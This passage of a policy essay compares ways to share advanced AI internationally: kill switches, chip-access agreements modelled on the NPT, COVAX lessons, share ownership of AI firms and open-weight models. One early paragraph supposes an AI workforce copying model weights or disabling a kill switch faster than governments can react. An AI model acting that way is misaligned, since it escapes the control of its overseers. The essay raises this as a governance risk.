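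Splitting the running model between countries would make it harder to steal. Each data centre could hold only some of the weights and pass its results to the next, so no single site would have the whole model. But data would have to cross borders several times for every answer, which would slow the service, and one broken connection could stop it.

Forethought's proposal does not specify whether any one leader could use the kill switches or several would have to agree. If any one leader could use them, the founders could respond quickly to an American takeover, but a dispute between Canada and South Korea could also cut off a hospital in Kenya. Requiring several leaders to agree would make accidental or spiteful shutdowns less likely, but it would give the United States more time to disconnect the switches.

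Even a good switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar doubted that checks and balances designed for human speeds would automatically work at the speed of AI. An AI workforce might copy the weights or disable a switch before eight governments could confer.

Divided keys and kill switches could still make a takeover slower, more visible and less certain to succeed. They would be most useful while the United States still needed something from its partners. It always needed its Intelsat partners, because an international call requires a ground station at each end, and the stations abroad were on their soil. If Washington had broken the agreement, it could have lost much of the network. A country with a finished AGI and enough chips to run it could do without its partners much more easily.

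This also makes the draft's promise to renegotiate less valuable. The founders would have to agree permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The Europeans could accept American control of Intelsat in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. If AGI instead made the United States stronger every year, its partners would have less bargaining power in the new talks than at the start. They would have the best chance of securing founders' consent, a say over prices and control of half the data centres before they delivered the chips.

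## Agreements that give access in return for safety commitments

Forethought's plan would let a country outside the AGI project earn benefits by accepting limits on its own AI training. Other researchers have designed whole agreements around that exchange, most of which don't involve a joint laboratory. Governments would accept safety rules and outside checks in return for chips, money or access to models. The usual precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has 191 members.

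### The nuclear bargain

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear programmes. In return, they get two promises. Article IV, as it appears in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, protects their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

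*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) finds that the promise to share nuclear technology has a fairly good record. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical help for its members in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. That is about 50% more growth than inflation, population growth and new members can explain. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968, and more than 30 have it now. Radiotherapy and other nuclear uses in medicine and farming have spread almost everywhere.

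Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years. The $156 million is modest when divided among the IAEA's 178 members, at under $1 million each. Most countries bought their reactors from companies that wanted to sell them.

Article IV also does not entitle any country to a particular technology. During the negotiations, several governments proposed a duty to supply nuclear fuel, but the amendments failed. The United States made clear that the wording would not override export controls or force anyone to sell. A group of supplier countries later restricted trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Developing countries have complained about such controls ever since. Goodman finds little evidence that the controls infringe anyone's treaty rights, but that is partly because the treaty promised little.

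India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow civil nuclear trade with it. Access loses much of its value as an incentive to join an agreement if a large enough country can get it without joining.

The disarmament promise has fared worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and every nuclear-armed state is modernising its arsenal, according to BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*. In May, the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer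 condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

Still, only four other countries have nuclear weapons today: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. So the bargain has limited the spread of weapons reasonably well, though the countries that already had them have kept their promises less well.

### Access as a reward for good regulation

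*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of exchange early in the debate on AI. It proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced models and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly. The paper compared the partnership to Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poor countries. More speculatively, it suggested offering membership only to countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use.

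Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, acknowledged that the Collaborative might spread the danger it was meant to control, because a model good enough to defend one country's computer systems is probably good enough to attack another's. They also acknowledged that access alone might do little for a country without reliable electricity, internet connections or trained staff.

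A second proposal relies more on penalties. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, want an International AI Organization to certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks how governments oversee air safety. It would work like this:

1. A first group of countries agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws meet the standards and whether officials enforce them.
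3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified ones.
4. They may also stop selling them AI chips and other inputs.

Each government, rather than the organisation, would inspect companies under its own law, perhaps through domestic licences. A country would have to promise to apply the trade bans before it could be certified, so the countries still outside would lose more trade each time a new member joined.

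The import ban would be hard to apply because the full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, extends it to goods made using AI from uncertified countries at any point in the supply chain. A customs officer can see that a phone runs an AI assistant, but not that an engineer used an uncertified model to design its battery. The ban on selling chips is easier to apply because there are few sellers and chips are physical objects.

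### Permission to buy chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country found non-compliant could qualify again later.

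The agreement would need active support only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the hardest steps in making the chips. Belfield points out that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot protect itself from a future ban by stockpiling them, as it could with uranium.

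Members would first give each chip an identity number and record every sale. Reports from six companies would be enough for a basic registry. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where the registry listed them. Chips made later could help prove their own location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometres away.

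Belfield considers smuggling under the existing export controls relatively small. Smuggled chips are a small share of the world total, but they may be about a third of China's. A registry would make smuggling harder, and a country that could regain legal access would have less reason to smuggle.

The reward is only permission to buy chips. This would matter a great deal to the United Arab Emirates or India, which want tens of thousands, but neither granting nor refusing it would affect a country that cannot afford any. Belfield's agency would therefore have a second task, copied from the IAEA, of promoting access and sharing benefits. That could include training and computing infrastructure, but the plan gives no budget for them and, judging by the IAEA's record, it could be small.

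### Halting new training while keeping existing models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a country gives up the right to build stronger models but can keep using existing ones.

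| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Training GPT-6 Astra took about 940 times as much compute as the limit allows. The Indian start-up Sarvam could reach the limit in a week with its subsidised chips. Under Belfield's plan, India could buy more chips and train a national model if it complied. Under this limit, it could still buy the chips but would mostly have to use them to run existing models.

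Within 120 days, members would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could continue selling services such as ChatGPT. Chip sales would normally be allowed to members and refused to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though members might end this access too.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, which could admit other members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council might be able to switch off members' chips remotely if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. A small member would therefore gain access to chips but no control over them. The draft's rules on training and chips do not require American or Chinese companies to sell anyone access to existing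 models.

The draft is partly out of date. Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models were safe to keep running, and warned that governments would need to control use as well as training once a model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Frontier models in late 2026 are much closer to both capabilities, so a halt agreed now might have to restrict some of the access that the draft was meant to preserve.

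Preserving peaceful uses may still be essential to winning support. Futter and Samuel (2023) argue in *Accommodating Nutopia* that the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons would not have been possible without protection for peaceful nuclear energy. Some Western governments and campaigners wanted to ban all nuclear technology. A halt to AI that left developing countries without useful models would probably meet the same resistance.

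### What a leading state could share, and why it might

These plans give little detail about what a poor country would receive. Clare, Manning and Dennis give three options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of research from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

| What is shared | What the recipient gains | Main drawback | What the provider can still withhold |
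|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as chips, data and training for staff | A chance to build its own models | Could spread dangerous capabilities and slow work at the frontier | Newer chips |
| Use of models, for instance at lower prices in poor countries | Quick access with nothing to build | Misuse | The service, at any moment |
| Money, for instance from a fund that owns shares in AI companies | Freedom to spend it on anything | Hard to set up, and gives no part in developing AI | Future payments |

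A say in decisions is missing, and a government could receive all three without getting one.

Leading states have selfish reasons to share access to AI. They could win customers and allies from a rival, or require recipients to follow safety rules in return. They could make an AI race less desperate by ensuring that the losers get something. They could also give other countries tools to stop cyberattacks or detect new diseases, which would make everyone safer.

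The first two reasons conflict. If the United States mainly wants to keep customers away from China, it will hesitate to refuse a country that rejects its safety rules, because that country might buy from China instead. Conditions work best when the suppliers agree on them, as Belfield's chip-making countries might, or when no rival offers anything as good.

Clare and colleagues also consider whether sharing is needed. Prices are falling, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. This is good evidence that ordinary AI spreads by itself, but much weaker evidence about the newest models, which a government can keep even from its closest allies, as Britain found in June 2026.

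The danger of spreading AI capability depends on what a country receives. A laboratory with its own chips and model weights can remove a model's safeguards. API customers might find a way around the safeguards but cannot remove them, and their access is easier to cut off. Defensive tools and repaired software, as under Project Glasswing, are the safest things to share. But the forms of sharing that are safest for the provider also leave the recipient most dependent, which is a drawback for a government that wants its own AI industry and an advantage for a leading state that wants influence.

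### COVAX as a test of promises made before scarcity

COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, is a useful test because governments joined it before anyone had a vaccine to share. Gavi, the World Health Organization and a vaccine research fund called CEPI set it up in 2020. Rich countries could buy vaccines through it, donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries, and every participant would first get enough for up to 20% of its population. The target was to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

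Rich governments endorsed COVAX while signing their own contracts with manufacturers. Canada reserved enough vaccine for several times its population and still took doses from COVAX's first round. COVAX raised its money later, so it was further back in the queue for doses. Britain began vaccinating on December 8, 2020, and the first COVAX shipment reached Ghana 11 weeks later.

COVAX had also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose in India, the government stopped most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November. COVAX didn't deliver its billionth dose until January 2022, so it delivered less than half of its 2021 target. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

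COVAX did much better once vaccines were plentiful. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and Gavi estimated that it had prevented 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones. By then the problem was often a shortage of refrigerators, health workers or people willing to be vaccinated. Ho and colleagues fear similar obstacles for AI.

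COVAX asked for no safety commitments, so it is evidence only of whether suppliers keep their side of such an agreement, and that evidence is discouraging. Governments served their own people first despite a promise to share, and an export ban overrode a contract. AI is easier to share in one respect, because a developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. But the chips to run them are as scarce as vaccines were in early 2021, and most of them are in one country.

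An AI scheme could reduce the risk by paying for computing time in advance, spreading it over several countries and storing copies of the weights outside the supplier's territory. The IAEA guards against a similar risk by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal fuel supply fails. A reserve of chips would be more expensive because the chips would need replacing every few years.

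### What governments have done

The Biden administration's January 2025 chip export rule was the closest any government has come to Belfield's plan. It sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy no advanced chips. Every other country, including India and 17 of the EU's 27 members, was limited to 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,840 units each.

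A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. A company that met American security standards could install up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. The commitments required in return were mainly about preventing theft and smuggling, not about testing models. The United States alone wrote the conditions and judged compliance.

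When the Trump administration announced the repeal in May 2025, it complained that the rule had reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. It then negotiated with governments individually. The United Arab Emirates reportedly reached a preliminary deal that month for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to an Emirati and a Saudi company, with security and reporting conditions. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

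**The United Nations.** An expert body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI in 2024. In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and cheap computing power in developing countries. At the price Amazon paid for hardware in Indiana, the full $3 billion would buy 60,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The General Assembly has also created a scientific panel, whose 40 members it approved over American objections, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can require a country to accept inspections or a company to supply a model.

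Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. The offer has few visible safety conditions. It would appeal to governments that dislike American export controls, but it doesn't give them a way to get Nvidia chips, which China itself struggles to buy.

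Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30, 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). In early December 2026, it was a plan for negotiations, with no agreed text. Countries could be asked to accept the independent checks in return for access, but Burnham did not offer chips or models to those that do.

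By late 2026, governments had discussed safety and access in separate forums, and the one rule that formally made access to chips depend on commitments had been abandoned 18 months earlier.

### Checking that countries comply

An agreement that gives access in return for safety commitments needs a way to detect cheating. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect finding sites to be quite difficult below 100.

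Inspectors must know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are, because the same hardware can switch from answering customers' questions to training a banned model within a day. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Chips that reliably report their own use might take another two to five years to develop. Until then, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access, which companies would resist for fear of losing trade secrets.

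A further difficulty is that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this number falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could match today's 10^24-operation model with about 1.2 × 10^22, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. They would therefore restrict research on AI methods as well, and verify the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. This is far more intrusive than counting chips, and also harder, because a scientist can work on an algorithm without a computer.

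The nuclear precedent suggests that these agreements may take years to develop. The IAEA began in 1957, but its model agreement for full inspections came only in the early 1970s. AI developers, by comparison, released several generations of models in the past three years.

### American and Chinese distrust

Belfield expects an agency of mainly American allies, without China, because of espionage fears and China's anger at export controls. Such a group could start sooner, but its members would limit themselves while a major competitor did not. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues make China a joint leader, which requires giving each side a veto and letting each independently verify the other's compliance.

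The United States could offer China legal access to American chips in return for safety commitments. Huawei makes far less AI compute than Nvidia, so this access would be worth a lot to China, though it will lose value as Chinese chips improve. But China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and trust that a later president would not cut off the chips anyway. The United States would have to trust that China had declared all its hardware, even though smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips there.

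### What smaller countries have to trade

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were often giving up a realistic option to build nuclear weapons. Sweden, for example, had spent years researching a bomb before it signed. Most governments today cannot train a frontier model, so their promise not to do so is worth little to the United States or China. That promise would be worth more if training got much cheaper, so the leading states have a reason to settle early and smaller states have a reason to wait.

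Some smaller countries have other things to offer, including chipmaking machines, cheap electricity, data-centre sites and large markets. They could ask for more by negotiating together. The most important thing to ask for is a duty to supply, which the NPT's negotiators rejected. Britain earned goodwill with Anthropic by helping to test Fable 5, but it had no legal claim on the US government when officials cut off the model.

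Even a written duty would need a penalty for breaking it. A small country cannot impose sanctions on the United States, but it could leave the agreement, as NPT members can with three months' notice. The threat of leaving could deter a breach somewhat if the country had chips on its own soil that nobody could switch off, because it could go back to training models. A country whose only reward was an API account would have nothing left to use once the supplier closed it.

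## Worldwide share ownership of AI companies

A country with nothing to trade for access to AI can still buy shares in the companies that control it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model in which companies develop AGI and people and governments anywhere can buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

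Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and does not claim great confidence in it. The status quo has since moved closer to the model. In mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not listed on a stock exchange. SpaceX, which bought xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic listed on November 19 and had set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were already listed, so OpenAI is the only one of the five leading developers that is still private.

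### How the model would work

Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", with these features:

- **Ownership.** Individuals, charities and governments could all invest. Any one foreign country, even a rival such as China, might own up to 20%.
- **Votes.** Anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders or other key parties might hold shares with 1,000.
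- **Corporate governance.** The board would meet more often than usual and have its own means of checking what the company was doing.
- **Regulation.** The US government could block unsafe products and halt development until the company met safety standards.
- **Protection.** The government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

The company would have more to lose from breaking these promises if it kept data centres and copies of its model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold electronic keys to its American data centres. Suppose 12 countries each send regular signed messages to these data centres, which run only while messages from at least five countries arrive. No single country could shut them down, but any eight could by withholding their messages.

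The model also works with several competing companies, and Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

### Why Bostrom prefers it when time is short

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a government-run AGI project. Bostrom objects that an American version would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. It would also need huge sums of public money and remove a safeguard, because at present either the company or the government can stop a dangerous model.

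An AGI project modelled on CERN or Intelsat would include more countries, but governments would first have to negotiate and fund it. A CERN-style project with staff from many countries would also struggle to keep its models secret. AI companies already exist, under laws that investors understand, so the argument that share ownership would be faster and easier to fund is convincing. Anthropic's offering and a private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, about three times what the Centre for Future Generations wants for its joint laboratory over three years.

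Bostrom also thinks American property law is more reliable than American treaties. Britain helped to build the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, including foreign-owned shares.

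Property law protects the money in a shareholding much better than it protects cooperation, so this comparison favours shares less than it seems to. Britain wanted nuclear technology in 1946, and compensation for a lost investment would not have supplied it.

### What 1% of Anthropic would cost and earn

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as part of a "novel" structure:

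| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
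| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Vietnam, a middle-income country of about 100 million people, could buy only Class A shares on the exchange. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares across all classes, based on the count in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), adjusted for the larger final offering. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, the company was worth about $1.19 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $1.75 trillion at the previous day's higher price, a figure that appears to include shares not yet issued.

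One percent is 134 million shares, which would cost $11.9 billion. That is about $120 for each person in Vietnam and roughly 2.4% of the country's yearly output.

If Anthropic's value rose tenfold, Vietnam's stake would be worth $119 billion, a gain of $107 billion or just over $1,000 per person. Anthropic would have to be worth $12 trillion, more than twice what Apple was worth in November 2026. If Anthropic also issued all of the roughly 2.8 billion shares that options and staff awards could add, Vietnam's stake would shrink to 0.82% and its gain to about $86 billion. Unless Anthropic paid dividends, the government would have to sell shares to spend the gain.

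A government could also lose money quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, and a 1% stake bought at that price would have lost $3 billion in value by the next day's close.

**Votes.** Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* lists 7.58 billion shares, apparently Class A alone, and a final batch took the total to about 7.7 billion. Vietnam would have 1.7% of the Class A votes, or about 0.9% of the general vote:

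134 million ÷ 7.7 billion × 49.9% ≈ 0.9%

That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to choose all three. The trust elects the other four. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that existing trustees appoint new ones, so shareholders have no say in choosing trustees either. If the founders voted together, they would outvote even a government that bought every Class A share. At Intelsat, by contrast, the largest member needed other members' support for important decisions.

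Vietnam's votes could matter if Anthropic's founders disagreed. When most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the votes is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders lose that share if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days. Buying shares in other developers would not help much, since founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta.

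This arrangement prevents investors who want quick profits from forcing Anthropic to weaken its safety precautions, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But it gives foreign shareholders far less influence than Bostrom hopes for, since he wants votes as well as profits to be widely distributed.

### How fair would it be?

Bostrom compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would score 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, because everyone else would have none. Share ownership is therefore slightly more equal, and taxes on the companies' profits could increase that advantage.

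The result holds for money if people own AI shares in the same pattern as other shares, but it does not hold for votes at Anthropic. If seven founders have 50.1% of the general vote and the rest of the vote follows the world pattern of share ownership, the score rises to 0.95–0.96, about the same as for the American government project.

Most people in poor countries cannot afford to buy shares themselves. One Anthropic share costs about a month's income for someone living on $3 a day, and a 1% stake costs roughly as much as Malawi produces in a year. Bostrom acknowledges this but argues that the same people would have even less under the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a privately held company. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers nationalisation. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for them, but Bostrom does not identify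 any that are willing to pay.

One reader of the paper objected to the windfall for founders and early investors, who they believed had increased the risk of human extinction. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth $21 billion at the November 20 price, but all have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. A reply suggested higher taxes on the largest gains, which the model allows as long as they stop well short of confiscation.

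### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review a purchase that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business. At companies with sensitive technology, it can also review a smaller purchase that brings a board seat, confidential technical information or a role in important decisions. Its rules generally exempt purely passive purchases of up to 10% of the votes, so Vietnam could probably buy its 1% without a review.

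President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 made a similar distinction. It welcomed passive investment from all countries but called for tighter limits on investors linked to China. A 20% Chinese stake with full voting rights, which Bostrom's example would permit, would almost certainly face review. As Bostrom notes, the committee can block a deal, cap foreign ownership or restrict investors' votes and access to information. American policy is thus fairly open to passive foreign investment but much less open to investment that gives foreigners influence over a company.

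### Shares don't include use of a model

A shareholder in Anthropic has no right to a Claude account. If the US government repeated its withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a Vietnamese hospital would lose access to the models even if the Vietnamese government owned 1% of the company, and the share price might also fall.

Anthropic's largest partners, Amazon and Google, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. Their shares carry no votes, so they rely on contracts for rights the shares do not give them. Zinner finds that suppliers' contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on the suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A government that wanted access could also negotiate a supply contract, although an American export ban could override it.

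Bostrom expects that the United States might restrict sales of the best AI to foreigners, and perhaps to its own citizens. He replies that foreign investors would at least share in the profits, and could use their votes to influence which products the company sells. The point about profits is reasonable. Shares could insure a country such as the Philippines against AI taking over call-centre work, because they might rise in value while wages fell. Investors' influence over products, however, would depend on votes that Anthropic's founders can outweigh.

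### What the host government could still do

The US government would be tempted to expropriate an AI company that became enormously profitable or essential to national defence. Bostrom's main answer is that rich and powerful shareholders, in the United States and abroad, would resist. They would have constitutional grounds to do so, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

That protection works better against outright seizure than against restrictions on a company's business. The June export controls took no one's shares but stopped a company from selling its products, and American courts seldom order compensation for such lost sales. Bostrom concedes that the government can also freeze foreign holdings during a security crisis. In August 2021, after the Taliban took Kabul, it froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in the United States.

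Data centres and model weights abroad would leave other countries with assets they could keep if the US government broke its promises. But the company would need that government's cooperation to put them there, since US officials can use export controls to stop chips, and possibly weights, from leaving. Those officials would have to agree to the safeguards before they were tempted to break them.

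### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund could hold AI shares for people who cannot afford their own. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a July report that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to an American fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI's own offer was 1% to 5%. The companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. The talks were in their early stages, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

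The payments could be small. Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $60 billion at the November 20 price, or $175 per American. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would give each person $7. If the shares rose tenfold, the fund could pay each person $70. Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Donations from all five leading developers would raise the total, but Americans would need a much larger stake, or a huge rise in AI profits, to receive a substantial income. Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake* that Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for much larger public stakes because AI companies benefited from publicly funded research.

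Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into its Public Benefit Fund. This is a larger commitment than OpenAI's because the shares are already in the fund. But the fund is Anthropic's, not a government's, and its shares carry no voting rights.

Norway's government has invested oil revenue abroad for three decades and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it doesn't depend on gifts. Poorer countries could borrow to do the same, and Bostrom cites proposals for debt-financed public investment in AI. If Vietnam borrowed its $11.9 billion at 6% interest, it would owe about $710 million a year, whether or not the shares rose. The American fund would exclude foreigners, but Bostrom also suggests a fund under United Nations control, which could include countries too poor to borrow.

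A government that regulates a company and owns part of it has a conflict of interest. Abdullahi (2026) raises this problem about OpenAI's offer in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Withdrawing a dangerous model could reduce the value of the public's shares. Officials might also treat a company that had donated a 5% stake more gently than one that had refused. Having independent managers hold non-voting shares would reduce the risk of this favoritism, but citizens would then have no say in the company through their fund.

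## Open-weight and publicly built models

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can use the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A shareholder in an AI company, by contrast, still needs the company's permission to use its models. But the developer of an open-weight model still decides whether to publish the next one, and users have to obtain the chips to run the one they have.

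Most open-weight developers publish the weights but not the training data. A *fully open* model also comes with its data and code, so others can check how the developer built it and, with enough compute, rebuild it. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese and not fully open. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained on a public supercomputer, is weaker but fully open.

### The hourly cost of a large open model

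The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Each answer uses only some of the weights, but the chips must hold them all in memory. The calculation below assumes that the operator stores each weight in half a byte, a common form of compression, and rents H100 chips at $2 an hour.

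| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Memory for 2.8 trillion weights | 1.4 terabytes |
| H100s needed to hold them, at 80 gigabytes each | 18 |
| H100s in three standard servers of eight | 24 |
| Rent per hour | $48 |
| Rent per year | About $420,000 |

The spare memory holds the conversations in progress. At a full byte per weight, the operator would need 40 chips and pay $80 an hour.

A ministry or a mid-sized company could afford this, but a village clinic could not. The rent is the same however many people use the model, so each person would pay 24 cents an hour if 200 people shared the servers, but $24 if only two did. The 5,000 GPU-hours that India's portal approves automatically would run the model for less than nine days.

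Small users are therefore better off buying access from a company that hosts the model for many customers. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can sell access to Kimi, whereas Anthropic can stop every seller of Claude at once. Epoch AI lists versions of Kimi and of GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Z.ai, that run on the American hosting services Fireworks and Together. If one host refuses a hospital, the hospital can go to another, though every host depends on the supply of chips.

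Users who can wait for frontier performance need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

### The Chinese models

DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model and has no recall clause. Other developers' terms vary. In data from May 2026, Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5 as unrestricted, but an earlier Kimi model as restricted. Alibaba, one of China's main open-weight developers, has published many of its Qwen models but already offers two of its strongest, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API.

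Open-weight models have become useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes start-ups and research institutions around the world that now depend on Chinese models.

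Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on who measures and what they test. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own combined measure, which it applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

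| Measured by | What they tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
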